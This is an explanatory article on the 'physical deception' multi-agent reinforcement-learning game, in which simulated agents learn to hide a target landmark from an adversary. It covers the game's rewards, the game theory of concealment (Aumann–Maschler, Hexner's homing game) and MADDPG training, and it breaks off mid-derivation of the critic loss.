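# Training a team of agents to hide its goal from an adversary

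## What is the hidden-target game?

Goal concealment is the problem of reaching a destination without revealing it to an observer who would benefit from knowing it. Since 2017, researchers have used a small simulated game called physical deception to test whether agents can learn to do this. A team of agents knows which of several landmarks is the target. A single adversary wants to reach the same target but doesn't know which one it is. The players exchange no messages, so the adversary can infer the target only from the team's positions.

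*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced the game as one of six tasks for testing a new learning algorithm. Its usual form has two team agents, one adversary and two landmarks, all discs on a plane. At the start, the simulator places the discs at random in a square and picks one landmark, with equal probability, as the target. The other is a decoy. The three agents then move simultaneously for 25 time steps while the landmarks stay put. Agents can pass through one another, so the team cannot protect the target by blocking the adversary.

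At each step, the team scores higher the closer its nearest agent is to the target and the farther the adversary is from it. The adversary scores higher the closer it is to the target. If both team agents go to the target, the adversary only has to follow them to find it. Their positions reveal much less about which landmark is the target if one agent goes to each.

The agents learn these tactics through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. In the 2017 experiments, the policy was a neural network with two layers of 64 units. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish.

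Each agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for a little less. Lowe and colleagues multiplied each reward by 0.95 for every step of delay, so a reward 24 steps away carried about 29% of the weight of an immediate one. The general setting is a Markov game, in which several agents act at once, the next state depends only on the present state and their joint actions, and each agent has its own reward. Physical deception is a partially observable Markov game, because each agent acts on its own observation and the adversary's observation leaves out the target.

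### The rewards

In the version of the game that programmers maintain today, the two rewards at each step are:

team reward = (adversary's distance from the target) − (nearest team agent's distance from the target)

adversary reward = −(adversary's distance from the target)

Both team agents receive the same reward. The original code, OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*, squares the distance in the adversary's reward but not in either term of the team's reward. The maintained version, in Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_adversary.simple_adversary*, uses unsquared distances throughout.

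The table gives the rewards for a single step in several arrangements, assuming the landmarks are 1 unit apart. This distance is close to typical, since two random points in the game's 2-by-2 square are about 1.04 units apart on average.

| Arrangement | Nearest team agent to target | Adversary to target | Team reward | Adversary reward, 2017 code | Adversary reward, maintained code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
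| One agent on each landmark, adversary halfway between | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| One agent on each landmark, adversary on the decoy | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| One agent on each landmark, adversary on the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents on the target, adversary just behind | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.1 |

Only the nearest team agent's distance to the target counts toward the reward, so a second agent there adds nothing. Sending that agent to the decoy doesn't lower the reward, and if it leaves the adversary halfway between the two landmarks, the team's reward for the step rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Lowe and colleagues illustrated two patterns in trained teams. In one, the agents covered both landmarks, and in the other, one agent ran straight for the target with the adversary behind it.

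The agents receive rewards at every step, including while they travel, so a team that hangs back to avoid giving anything away loses reward during the delay. The game is also not zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is not always the other's loss. For example, a team that wanders away from the target lowers its own reward without raising the adversary's. In the maintained version, when a team agent's reward is added to the adversary's, the adversary's distance from the target cancels out, leaving minus the team's distance.

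### What each side observes and can do

With two team agents and two landmarks, each observation is a short list of coordinates. Two numbers give each position relative to the agent that receives the list.

- A team agent receives ten numbers: the position of the target, the positions of both landmarks, and the positions of the adversary and the teammate.
- The adversary receives eight: the positions of both landmarks and of both team agents.

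The target appears in green on the screen, but only for human viewers. The code collects the landmarks' colours and then leaves them out of the observation. The observation also omits the reward, so the adversary cannot find the target during an episode by noticing that its score improves.

The observations also leave out velocities. The description at the top of Farama Foundation's source file says that agents on the team observe their own position and velocity, but the function below it returns neither, and they would not fit in the observation's ten numbers. The documentation for MPE2, the current successor to that code, omits both (Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary*).

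The policies in the 2017 experiments were feed-forward networks, which have no memory of earlier steps. An adversary of that kind can't see how fast the team agents are moving or where they came from, so it has to infer the target from their current positions relative to the landmarks and to itself. An adversary with memory could get more information from the same episode.

The adversary can tell the two team agents apart because the code always lists them in the same order in the snapshot. If the first agent always took the target and the second always took the decoy, an adversary with enough training could follow the first. To conceal the target, the agents must therefore split up in a way that doesn't depend on which landmark is the target.

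Each agent has five actions: do nothing, or push left, right, down or up. The maintained version also offers continuous actions. A push changes the agent's velocity, and the simulator removes a quarter of the existing velocity at every step, so agents coast and cannot change direction instantly. Episodes last 25 steps by default in the maintained code.

### Should an unsure adversary hover?

Squaring the adversary's distance changes what it should do when it does not know the target. Let the adversary's belief p be the probability it assigns to landmark A being the target, so landmark B has probability 1 − p. Let the landmarks be a distance D apart, and let the adversary stand on the line between them, at a distance x from A.

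With plain distances, its expected distance from the target is

p·x + (1 − p)·(D − x).

This is linear in x. If p is one half, the result is D/2 wherever the adversary stands, so staying in the middle is as good as picking a landmark at random. If p is even slightly above one half, the adversary does best on top of A. An adversary in the maintained game should therefore go to whichever landmark seems more likely to be the target.

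With squared distances, the expected penalty is

p·x² + (1 − p)·(D − x)²,

which is smallest at x = (1 − p)·D. Now the adversary should stand at the average of the two landmarks, weighted by its belief. At even odds that is the midpoint, where the expected penalty is D²/4, half of what it would be on either landmark. With a belief of 0.7 in A, the best spot is still three tenths of the way towards B. In the 2017 code, then, an unsure adversary does best by hovering, and in the maintained code it gains nothing by it on any single step.

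In the maintained game, the middle is a good place for the adversary to wait if it expects to learn more later in the episode, because it is never far from either landmark. The game's tie at even odds occurs only with two landmarks. With four landmarks at the corners of a square and equal belief in each, the centre is better than any corner, even with plain distances.

The difference also affects the team. At even odds, the adversary ends up D/2 from the target on average in either version, whether it hovers or guesses. If the team's positions reveal enough to justify a belief of 0.7 in one candidate target, an adversary playing the squared game hedges, and its average distance falls only to 0.42D. In the plain game, which is the maintained version, it commits to the likelier target, and the average falls to 0.30D. A partial leak therefore hurts the team more in the maintained version, so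 results from the two versions are not interchangeable.

Hovering also complicates the scoring. Lowe and colleagues counted an adversary as successful if it was within a small distance of the target. An adversary that hovers at the midpoint will usually fail that test even though its squared reward favours hovering there, so a low success rate need not mean that it learned badly. The published code is good evidence of the reward they used, but not proof. Their paper describes the rewards only in words, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates OpenAI's code repository to 17 August 2017, some two months after the work was announced.

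### Hiding and misleading

"Deception" in this game can mean hiding the true goal or misleading the observer into believing in a false one, and the two are easy to confuse. Masters and Sardina, who formalised the problem for path planning in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, call hiding "dissimulation" and misleading "simulation". Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, trace the pair to a general theory of deception. In robotics, *Deceptive Robot Motion* (2015) also treats communicating false information and hiding information altogether as two forms of deceptive movement.

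For a moving agent, the corresponding tactics are ambiguity and exaggeration. Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026) say in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* that several earlier works have converged on these two. An ambiguous path fits several destinations about equally well, while an exaggerated one veers towards a false destination as if it were the real one.

The probability that the adversary assigns to the true target distinguishes hiding from misleading exactly. It should be one half before anyone moves. A team that hides keeps it at one half, while a team that misleads pushes it lower so that the adversary heads for the decoy. Both behaviours can satisfy a common criterion reported by Cao and colleagues, under which an action is deceptive if the real goal does not dominate the others in probability.

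The team can get a higher reward by misleading the adversary. In the example above, the reward is 1 if one agent is on the target and the adversary has been lured to the decoy, compared with 0.5 if the adversary hovers. But if both agents go to the decoy and the adversary follows, the team and the adversary are both 1 unit from the target, so the reward is 0.

Whether a lure works depends on what the adversary expects. Fang and colleagues model theirs as a passive observer who assumes that agents follow an optimal path, so exaggeration can fool it for as long as it keeps that assumption. In physical deception, the adversary trains alongside the team. If the team habitually feinted towards the decoy, an adversary that learned the habit would go to the other landmark. Covering both landmarks does not depend on the adversary being mistaken. In the stricter vocabulary this is hiding, although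 Lowe and colleagues describe it as deceiving the adversary.

### Where the game came from and who still uses it

The game takes place in a two-dimensional world of discs and landmarks that OpenAI credits to Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, who built it earlier to study how groups of agents develop a language. Both also co-wrote the 2017 paper. OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017), argues that competition between agents supplies its own curriculum, because the opponents' skill sets the difficulty. Another of the six tasks, covert communication, also requires secrecy, since two agents who share a random key must pass a message that an eavesdropper cannot reconstruct. The team in physical deception has no such key and must hide its target through movement alone.

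OpenAI no longer updates the game's code, and researchers now mostly use the game through maintained libraries. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) used it this way to test a training method that needs less computation. The teams had three to nine agents, with as many landmarks as team members and still only one adversary.

Other recent work uses the same name for a game with different rules. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) used a team of three agents, restricted what they could observe, lengthened the episodes to 80 steps and gave the team reward only at the end. They describe the task as coordinating to block the adversary and do not mention concealing the target, so a high team reward in their version is weak evidence of hiding. Restricted observation alone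 may undermine the game. MPE2 can show each agent only its nearest neighbours and landmarks, and the Farama Foundation warns that under tight limits a team may be unable to split up and cover every landmark.

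## How much is a hidden goal worth, and what does the best concealment look like?

The value of concealment is how much better the informed side does when its goal is hidden than when the adversary knows it, assuming both sides play optimally. Physical deception is too complicated to solve by hand because it has 25 steps and its agents coast. A version with a single move can be solved by hand, and it shows why a team can benefit from hiding its goal when a lone agent cannot.

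### One move and two landmarks

The simplified game here is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Two landmarks lie 1 unit apart, and each is equally likely to be the target. The adversary sees the team's positions before choosing its own, which can be anywhere on the plane. The rewards are those of the maintained code, so the team's score is the adversary's distance from the target minus the team's own distance.

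If the adversary knows the target, it stands there, and the team can do no better than 0.

When the adversary doesn't know the target and two team agents cover both landmarks, their positions are the same whichever landmark is the target. The adversary still gives each landmark a probability of one half, so its smallest possible expected distance from the target is 0.5. One team agent is on the target, so the team scores 0.5. The team cannot do better, because the adversary could ignore the agents, stand at the midpoint and always be exactly 0.5 from the target. The value of concealment is therefore 0.5.

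A lone agent gains nothing by hiding its goal. Wherever it goes, the adversary can stand in the same place, which makes their distances to the target equal and the score 0. The adversary may have an even better reply, so the agent can't count on scoring above 0. If the agent waits at the midpoint and the adversary joins it, both are 0.5 from the target and the score is 0. If the agent bluffs by going to the decoy 70% of the time, an adversary that knows this habit goes to the other landmark. The adversary's average distance is then 0.3 while the agent's is 0.7, so the score is −0.4.

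Copying fails once there is a second agent, because only one of the two is on the target and the adversary can't tell which from their positions.

The value of concealment also depends on how evenly the adversary's initial belief is split between the two landmarks. If the adversary starts with probability p that landmark A is the target, it goes to the likelier landmark, and a team that covers both scores the smaller of p and 1 − p. At p = 0.9 that is only 0.1, so concealment is worth little when the adversary already has a good guess.

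With N landmarks, each 1 unit from every other, and N agents to cover them, an adversary that has to pick a landmark is wrong with probability (N − 1)/N. That is also its expected distance from the target: 1/2 for two landmarks, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four. The distance formula applies to at most three landmarks on a flat plane, because no more than three points there can all be the same distance apart. An adversary that can stand anywhere does better than one that has to pick a landmark, since the centre of a triangle with sides of 1 is 0.577 from each corner. At the centre of a unit square, it is 0.707 from the target, compared with an average of 0.854 at a corner.

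The number of agents can matter more than the number of landmarks. Suppose k agents cover the target and k − 1 decoys, which they pick at random from a larger set. The adversary can rule out every uncovered landmark but can't tell which of the covered ones is the target, so the team scores (k − 1)/k however many landmarks there are, which is 0 for a single agent. If everyone has to stand on a landmark, the adversary can keep the team from scoring higher by picking an agent at random and going to the same landmark.

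In the real game, the two landmarks are about 1.04 units apart on average, so a team in position can expect a reward of at most roughly 0.52 per step against an adversary that has had time to reach the midpoint.

### The concave envelope

Full concealment is best in the one-move game, but not in every game. The general theory comes from Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who worked on it in 1966–68. Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, dates their published book to 1995. Renault's (2018) survey lists questions the field addresses, including how much of its information a player should use and whether one can quantify the value of having it.

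The setting is a zero-sum game with one-sided information. Chance picks one of two states, and only the informed player learns which. The players then play the same small matrix game repeatedly. Both see every action, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs, which would reveal the state. The informed player wants a high average payoff.

Let p be the uninformed player's belief in state 1. The non-revealing value, u(p), is the value of a single round in which neither player knows the state, so both face the average of the two payoff tables. An informed player can always get u(p) by ignoring its information.

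The informed player may be able to do better by revealing a little information. It can first choose its action at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, so that each action moves the observer's belief to a new value. This is called belief splitting, and it can produce any set of new beliefs whose average, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the old belief. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) describes this result, the splitting lemma, as a measure of how far an informed player can manipulate an observer through a public announcement.

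Suppose the informed player splits the belief p into p₁ and p₂, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, and reveals nothing afterwards. Its payoff is λ·u(p₁) + (1 − λ)·u(p₂), which lies on the straight line between two points on the graph of u. The best payoff over all splits is Cav u(p), where Cav u, the concave envelope of u, is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. Aumann and Maschler proved that Cav u(p) is also the value of the infinitely repeated game, so no other scheme can beat the best single split.

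Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019), in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, give the intuition for the upper limit. The opponent's belief can move, but its expected change is always zero, and a probability that behaves this way must converge. By then the informed player reveals almost nothing and earns about u at the final belief. Averaged over the possible final beliefs, this payoff can't exceed Cav u(p). In a game of n rounds, the informed player may get slightly more because its opponent has less time to learn, but the excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

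### When to hide, reveal or do some of each

Aumann and Maschler's examples, which Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues adapt, cover all three cases. The informed player chooses Top or Bottom, and the opponent chooses Left or Right. Only Top–Left (TL) and Bottom–Right (BR) can give a nonzero payoff. The last three columns give the informed player's average payoff per round at even odds.

| Game | State 1 | State 2 | Hide everything | Reveal everything | Best play |
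|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | TL pays 1 | BR pays 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Second | TL pays −1 | BR pays −1 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | TL pays 1, BR pays 2 | TL pays −2, BR pays −1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

In the first game, an informed player that always chooses Top in state 1 reveals the state, so the opponent switches to Right and loses nothing. If the informed player instead chooses Top or Bottom with equal probability in both states, the opponent learns nothing and loses an average of 1/4 per round whatever it plays. Here u(p) = p(1 − p) is concave, so the informed player gains nothing from a split.

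The second game reverses the signs of the payoffs. The informed player can avoid every loss by choosing Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2, which reveals the state but does no harm. If the player acts as if it doesn't know the state, it loses 1/4 a round when p = 1/2. The non-revealing value is −p(1 − p) and its concave envelope is 0 everywhere, so the best play is to reveal the state fully.

The third game is more interesting. Its non-revealing value is −2/3 at p = 0, climbs to 0 at p = 1/3, stays there until p = 2/3 and then rises to 2/3 at p = 1. At even odds, hiding gives 0, and revealing gives 2/3 half the time and −2/3 the other half, which is also 0. But the informed player can split the belief between 1/3 and 1:

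- In state 2, it always sends signal X, which can be any agreed pattern of opening moves.
- In state 1, it tosses a coin and sends X or Y.

Signal Y can only come from state 1, so it raises the belief in state 1 to 1. Signal X comes from state 2 twice as often as from state 1, so it lowers that belief to 1/3. X occurs three quarters of the time and gives the informed player 0 a round, while Y occurs a quarter of the time and gives it 2/3. The average is 1/6, which is better than either hiding or revealing.

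All of this gives a general formula for the value of concealment in a repeated game:

Cav u(p) − [p·u(1) + (1 − p)·u(0)].

The bracketed term is the payoff when the opponent knows the state. At even odds, the formula gives 1/4, 0 and 1/6 for the three games. The result is never negative, because the informed player can always reveal the state.

The same reasoning applies to the landmark game. A team that covers both landmarks gets the smaller of p and 1 − p, a tent-shaped function that is concave, so the team should hide its goal completely. The 2017 code uses squared distances, so the adversary stands at the belief-weighted average of the landmark positions and the team gets 2p(1 − p), which is also concave. A lone agent that reveals nothing gets 0 at every belief, so it also gains nothing by splitting the adversary's belief.

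The splitting rule also limits what a team can achieve by misleading its opponent. In state 1 of the third game, signal X lowers the opponent's belief in the true state from 1/2 to 1/3. But in state 2 the same signal raises that belief to 2/3. Signal Y raises it to 1 whenever it is sent. The average over all cases is 2/3. If the two states start at even odds and the opponent knows the strategy and updates correctly, this average can never fall below 1/2, so a team that misleads the opponent in some episodes must reveal information in others.

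### Beyond the repeated matrix game

*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the theorem to a much wider class of payoffs, those that depend only on what happens in the long run. The most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u, but the game may no longer have a single value that both sides can secure.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that if the state can change during play, the informed player may alternate between phases in which it reveals nothing and phases in which it reveals something. Information it revealed earlier goes out of date, so it can have a reason to reveal more.

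The uninformed player has a harder problem, because working out a belief about the state from the informed player's actions requires knowing how that player would have acted in each state. Li and Shamma (2017) point out in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* that the informed player can base its strategy on this belief because it knows its own strategy, but the uninformed player cannot. In long games, the uninformed player instead tracks how it has done under each possible state and tries to protect itself against the worst of them.

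Physical deception also differs from the matrix games because its players have physical positions. A step towards one landmark is a signal, but it can also take the agent farther from another. The most similar game with an exact solution is a homing game that G. Hexner published in 1979.

### Hexner's homing game

Two players move towards one of two possible targets. The informed player knows which one counts, and wants to finish closer to it than its opponent. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, write the informed player's expected cost as

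J = E[ ∫₀ᵀ (u₁ᵀR₁u₁ − u₂ᵀR₂u₂) dt + ‖x₁(T) − zθ‖²_K₁ − ‖x₂(T) − zθ‖²_K₂ ].

Player 1 is the informed player. Each player has a state x (its position and velocity) and a control u (its acceleration). The hidden θ is −1 or 1, so the target is at −z or z. The matrices R weight each player's effort, and the matrices K weight its squared distance from the target at the final time T. The cost is the sum of these two terms for the informed player minus the same sum for the adversary.

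When payoffs are written as costs, the informed player tries to minimize them, so papers that use this convention replace the concave envelope with the largest convex function on or below the non-revealing cost, written Vex. The informed player does best to hide its goal when the non-revealing cost is convex and to reveal it when that cost is concave.

In this game, as in physical deception, the score is a difference between two distances from a target that only one side knows. But here the distances are squared and count only at the end, effort is penalized, and the informed side has only one player. A lone agent gained nothing from hiding in the one-move game, but it can gain here because the adversary can no longer copy it instantly.

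The solution rests on a simplification. At each moment, each player steers as if the target were at some point zθ̃, and the only question is which θ̃ to use. Apart from a part fixed by the starting positions, the cost becomes

E[ ∫₀ᵀ ( (θ̃₁ − θ)²·d₁(t) − (θ̃₂ − θ)²·d₂(t) ) dt ],

where d₁(t) and d₂(t) are the prices that the two players pay at time t for steering towards the wrong place. If the target is known, both steer straight for it and this part of the cost is 0. If it is hidden, the adversary does best to steer towards the average of the two targets, weighted by its belief. This is the hovering that the squared reward in the 2017 code favours. An informed player that wants to reveal nothing steers for the same point. The squared error then averages 4p(1 − p), so hiding costs the informed player 4p(1 − p)·(d₁ − d₂) per unit of time.

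That is a gain as long as d₁ is smaller than d₂, meaning that steering wrongly hurts the adversary more. The informed player should therefore hide its goal until the critical time t_r, when the accumulated total of d₁ − d₂ is lowest. It acts identically for both targets until then, after which it heads openly for the real one and the adversary follows. If D is the accumulated total at t_r, which is negative whenever hiding helps, concealment is worth 4p(1 − p)·|D|. This value is greatest at even odds. If the two players are equally agile, d₁ equals d₂, so D is 0 and secrecy is worthless, as it was for the lone agent with a copying adversary.

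### Choosing when to start the race

The critical time is easier to understand in a special case where both players start at rest, halfway between targets at −1 and 1, with one unit of time to play. While the target is hidden and the odds are even, the best place for both players to be is the midpoint, so neither moves. The informed player only has to choose when to set off, and then both race to the target.

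For a player with time s left and a penalty of r per unit of squared acceleration, the minimum effort penalty for covering a distance m is 3rm²/s³. Adding the squared shortfall (1 − m)² and choosing m to minimize the sum gives a total penalty of 3r/(3r + s³). The next table sets r to 0.025 for the informed player and 0.1 for the adversary, the values Ghimire and colleagues use along the direction between the targets.

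| Race starts at | Informed player's cost | Adversary's cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (target known from the start) | 0.07 | 0.23 | −0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.42 | −0.26 |
| 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.95 | −0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

If the race starts at once, the adversary has time to make up for its slower acceleration, and if it starts at 0.9, neither player has time to get far. The informed player's advantage is greatest when s³ = 3√(r₁r₂), which gives a start at about 0.47. By waiting until then, the informed player roughly doubles its advantage, from 0.16 when the adversary knows the target to 0.33.

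Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, computed a two-dimensional version in ten steps of 0.1, with targets at plus and minus 1 on one axis. Their program recovered the exact solution, with a critical time of about 0.5. They also plotted the best play when the adversary knows the target, and report that hiding it significantly improves the informed player's result. The 2024 paper put the critical time at 0.4. The step size of 0.1 probably explains some of the gap. The exact weights also matter, because the formula in the 2026 paper halves the penalty on effort, which would move the hand-calculated time from 0.47 to 0.58.

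Waiting hurts the team in this game, as it hurts an agent that hides its destination on a graph. A team of two with two landmarks can often avoid most of this loss. One agent can go to each landmark immediately and stay there, as the trained teams of Lowe and colleagues did, so they never have to reveal anything. But because the split can't depend on which landmark is the target, the agent sent to the target may start far away, and the team then takes longer to reach it than if it weren't hiding its goal.

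### When the simple rule fails

Hexner's rule of hiding, then revealing everything at once, depends on the details of his game. In 2024, Ghimire and colleagues changed one of them so that the informed player loses outright if the adversary comes within 0.05 units of it. They present their version as a simplified man-to-man matchup in American football. Heading for the middle can now get the informed player caught, so it has to dodge while it hides. Its best strategy involves random moves that may reveal only part of what it knows.

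With the adversary's starting point fixed, the informed player hid its goal longest, measured by how long the belief took to reach certainty, when it started about equally far from both targets. This makes sense because a player that starts close to one target gives up more by pretending to be undecided.

A drone-landing game in the 2026 paper illustrates a similar point. The drone has two possible landing zones, and its target also determines whether errors across or along the field matter more. The best moment to reveal the target depends on where the players are and on the current belief, so there is no single critical time. Ghimire and colleagues therefore recomputed the strategy at every step, which took about 72 milliseconds on average. With random disturbances to the adversary's velocity, recomputing lowered the drone's cost by 0.105 on average over 1,600 runs. Individual runs varied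 much more, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

### Why a computer can solve these games

General-purpose methods for games with hidden information, such as those behind strong poker programs, search over every action a player might take. But a player that can accelerate in any direction has infinitely many possible actions. Even if a coarse grid limits each side to U actions per time step, there are U²ᴷ possible games over K steps, which is too many to search.

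Belief splitting avoids this problem. If there are two possible targets, the belief is a single number, and the best split needs at most two new values. The informed player therefore needs to randomise over at most two actions at any moment, one for each belief it wants to produce. Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, used this idea to build a solver that searches directly for the two actions and their probabilities. To produce belief pₖ with overall probability λₖ, an informed player whose target is i chooses the matching action with probability λₖ·pₖ(i)/p(i). The signals X and Y in the third matrix game follow this rule.

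*Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2P0S Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the full proof. With two targets, the informed side needs at most two actions at each decision and the uninformed side at most three. Over ten steps, that leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths to search for the informed side's strategy and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for the uninformed side's.

The result requires that both sides observe all movements exactly, that the motion contain no randomness, and that it make no difference which side commits first at any instant. With noise, the informed player can no longer control the other side's belief precisely. Physical deception does not meet the first condition because the adversary does not observe velocities.

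Ghimire and colleagues also tested how well learning programs find the known solution of Hexner's game. Their own solver learned to hide the target, but for slightly too long. Over 50 runs of a ten-step game, it revealed the target at 0.60 on average, compared with a correct time of 0.5. They then tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a related method called MMD. Both failed even in a one-step game where the right answer is to go to the target. A third method, R-NaD, did better with little tuning. When the researchers built the two-action structure into the policy network, PPO-style training came close to the correct strategy. They suspect that the standard methods do poorly because they tend to keep some probability on every action, while the best play puts all of it on a few. The comparison is a little uneven, since the standard methods had to choose from a fixed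 grid of 100 actions and the modified one could choose any acceleration.

### Eleven against eleven

The largest test was a simulated American football play with 22 players on a flat field. The attacking team knows which of two plays it will run, while the defence has only a belief about which it will be. The first play is a run, in which the running back carries the ball straight up the field behind his blockers. The team's score is his forward progress minus 0.8 times his distance from the centre line. The second is a pass, and the score is the forward position of the attacker who gets furthest upfield.

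Every player is a point that chooses its acceleration at each of ten time steps. The teams line up in realistic formations. As two opponents approach each other, their velocities blend and they lose the ability to accelerate. This stickiness replaces hard collisions and keeps the game smooth, so the solver can calculate how a small change in any player's movement would alter the result. The attack also incurs a penalty when the running back is likely to be tackled.

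Even if each component of acceleration could take only ten values, the game would have about 10⁴⁴⁰ paths. The solver took 30 minutes on a laptop. In the solution, the attack moves the same way for both plays for the first 0.5 seconds, then commits to one, either sending the running back up the middle or faking and going wide. The defence either closes in on the ball carrier or stays back to guard against the pass.

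As a check, the researchers let each team in turn switch to its best reply against the other. The movements stayed much the same, which suggests that the strategies are close to optimal for this simulated game. It is less clear how closely the game resembles football. Ghimire and colleagues call their half second comparable to the roughly one second that a coaching analysis allows before a play becomes obvious, but the two differ by a factor of two. The simulation also uses a normalised field and speed limits that its designers chose, and its passing play has no ball in flight and only rewards getting an attacker far upfield.

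One solver also controls all eleven attackers, so they don't have to learn separately to hide the same play. The researchers don't report how well the attack would do against a defence that knew the play, so the half second measures how long hiding it is useful, but not how much the attack gains by doing so.

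## How is the team trained to hide its target?

The football solver moved all eleven attackers at once, but in physical deception the two team agents and the adversary each have their own policy network, and all three learn at the same time. Lowe and colleagues compared two ways of training them. With DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), each agent learns independently. With MADDPG, the multi-agent version they introduced, the agents share information during training but not afterwards.

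### What goes wrong when each agent learns alone

DDPG trains two networks for each agent, an actor and a critic. The actor is the agent's policy. The critic estimates an action's Q-value, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. The critic learns from the rewards that follow each action, and the actor shifts towards actions with higher Q-values. OpenAI explains that learning from a critic's estimate is more stable than learning directly from the reward, which can vary considerably.

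DDPG was designed for a single agent in a world with fixed rules. An agent that learns alone treats the other agents as part of the world, but their behavior changes as they learn. Early in training, the adversary may wander at random, so a team agent gains nothing by going to the decoy. Once the adversary has learned to follow the team, going there can draw it away from the target. The agent can't tell from its own observation why the value of the move has changed.

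Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write out where the trouble enters. In simplified form, the value of action aᵢ to an agent i that learns alone is

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · [rᵢ + γ · (value of the next state)].

Here s is the current state, rᵢ is agent i's reward and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over every combination of actions a₋ᵢ that the other agents might take, and π₋ᵢ is the probability that they take it. Although the game's rules are fixed, π₋ᵢ changes whenever another agent learns, so the environment is non-stationary from agent i's point of view.

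Training on old experience makes this worse. DDPG stores every step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, which makes learning more stable and gets more use out of each episode. But steps stored early in training show how an earlier version of the adversary reacted. Lowe and colleagues' buffer held a million steps, or 40,000 episodes, so one batch could mix reactions from very different versions of the adversary.

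Foerster and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first weights each stored step by the probability that the other agents would take the same actions now, divided by the probability when the step was stored. If the adversary had a 50% chance of heading for the decoy when the step was stored and has a 5% chance now, the step's weight is 0.1. The second adds an input to the Q-network that indicates how old the step is. Both helped in a combat task from the video game StarCraft.

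Learning alone also gives each agent noisy feedback, because its reward depends on what the other agents do. Lowe and colleagues illustrate this with N agents that each choose 0 or 1 at random and receive a reward only if all of them choose 1. A single trial pushes the policies in the right direction with probability 0.5ᴺ, which is one in eight for three agents and about one in a thousand for ten. Physical deception gives a reward at every step, so its feedback is less sparse, but it can still mislead. If one agent correctly heads for the decoy while its teammate drifts away from the target, the team's reward falls and training discourages the first agent's good move.

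### Central critics and separate actors

MADDPG uses centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, each agent's critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents, while its actor receives only that agent's own observation. The critics aren't needed after training, so the agents can play using only their own observations.

The table shows how many numbers each network receives in the two-landmark game, assuming each action consists of five numbers, as in the continuous version of the maintained code.

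| Network | Team agent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 10 | 8 |
| Critic of an agent learning alone (DDPG) | 15 | 13 |
| Central critic (MADDPG) | 43 | 43 |

The 43 numbers are the three observations, which contain 28 numbers, and the three actions. With N team agents and N landmarks, the total is 4N² + 11N + 5, or 113 for four agents and 428 for nine. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge this growth as a drawback and suggest a critic that considers only nearby agents.

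A central critic adds less for the team than the table suggests. Each team agent already observes where everything is relative to itself, so it could work out the other agents' observations by subtraction. The only new information is the other agents' actions. The adversary's critic gains more because the team's observations include the target's position.

The adversary's actor still doesn't receive that position. Suppose the team's positions look the same whichever landmark is the target. The critic's estimates then push the actor towards landmark A in half the samples and towards B in the other half. The actor can't distinguish the two cases, so if distances are squared, it learns to hover midway between the landmarks. If the team's positions tend to reveal the target, the actor is pushed more strongly towards the likelier landmark and learns to favour it. It behaves as if it had estimated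 how likely each landmark is to be the target, although no part of the program calculates this.

MADDPG can train opponents together because each critic learns only from its own agent's reward. The same move can therefore have a high value for the team and a low one for the adversary. COMA, a method from the same period, used one central critic for all its agents. That works for a team with a shared reward, but a single value can't represent opposed rewards. In physical deception, MADDPG trains a separate critic for each of the two team agents, even though they have the same reward and their critics should converge on the same values.

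### The critic's loss and the actor's gradient

Agents 1 and 2 are the team, and agent 3 is the adversary. During training, the agents add random noise to their actions so that they try moves their policies wouldn't choose. After each step, the program stores the three agents' actions and rewards, along with all their observations from just before the step (x) and just after it (x′).

To train agent i's critic, the program draws a random batch of stored steps and reduces the loss

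L(wᵢ) = E[(Qᵢ(x, a₁, a₂, a₃) − yᵢ)²],

where

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ·Q′ᵢ(x′, a′₁, a′₂, a′₃) and a′ₖ = μ′ₖ(o′ₖ).

- wᵢ stands for the critic's weights, and E is the average over the batch.
- Qᵢ is the critic's current estimate, and yᵢ is the value it should move towards: the reward from the stored step plus the discounted value of what comes next.
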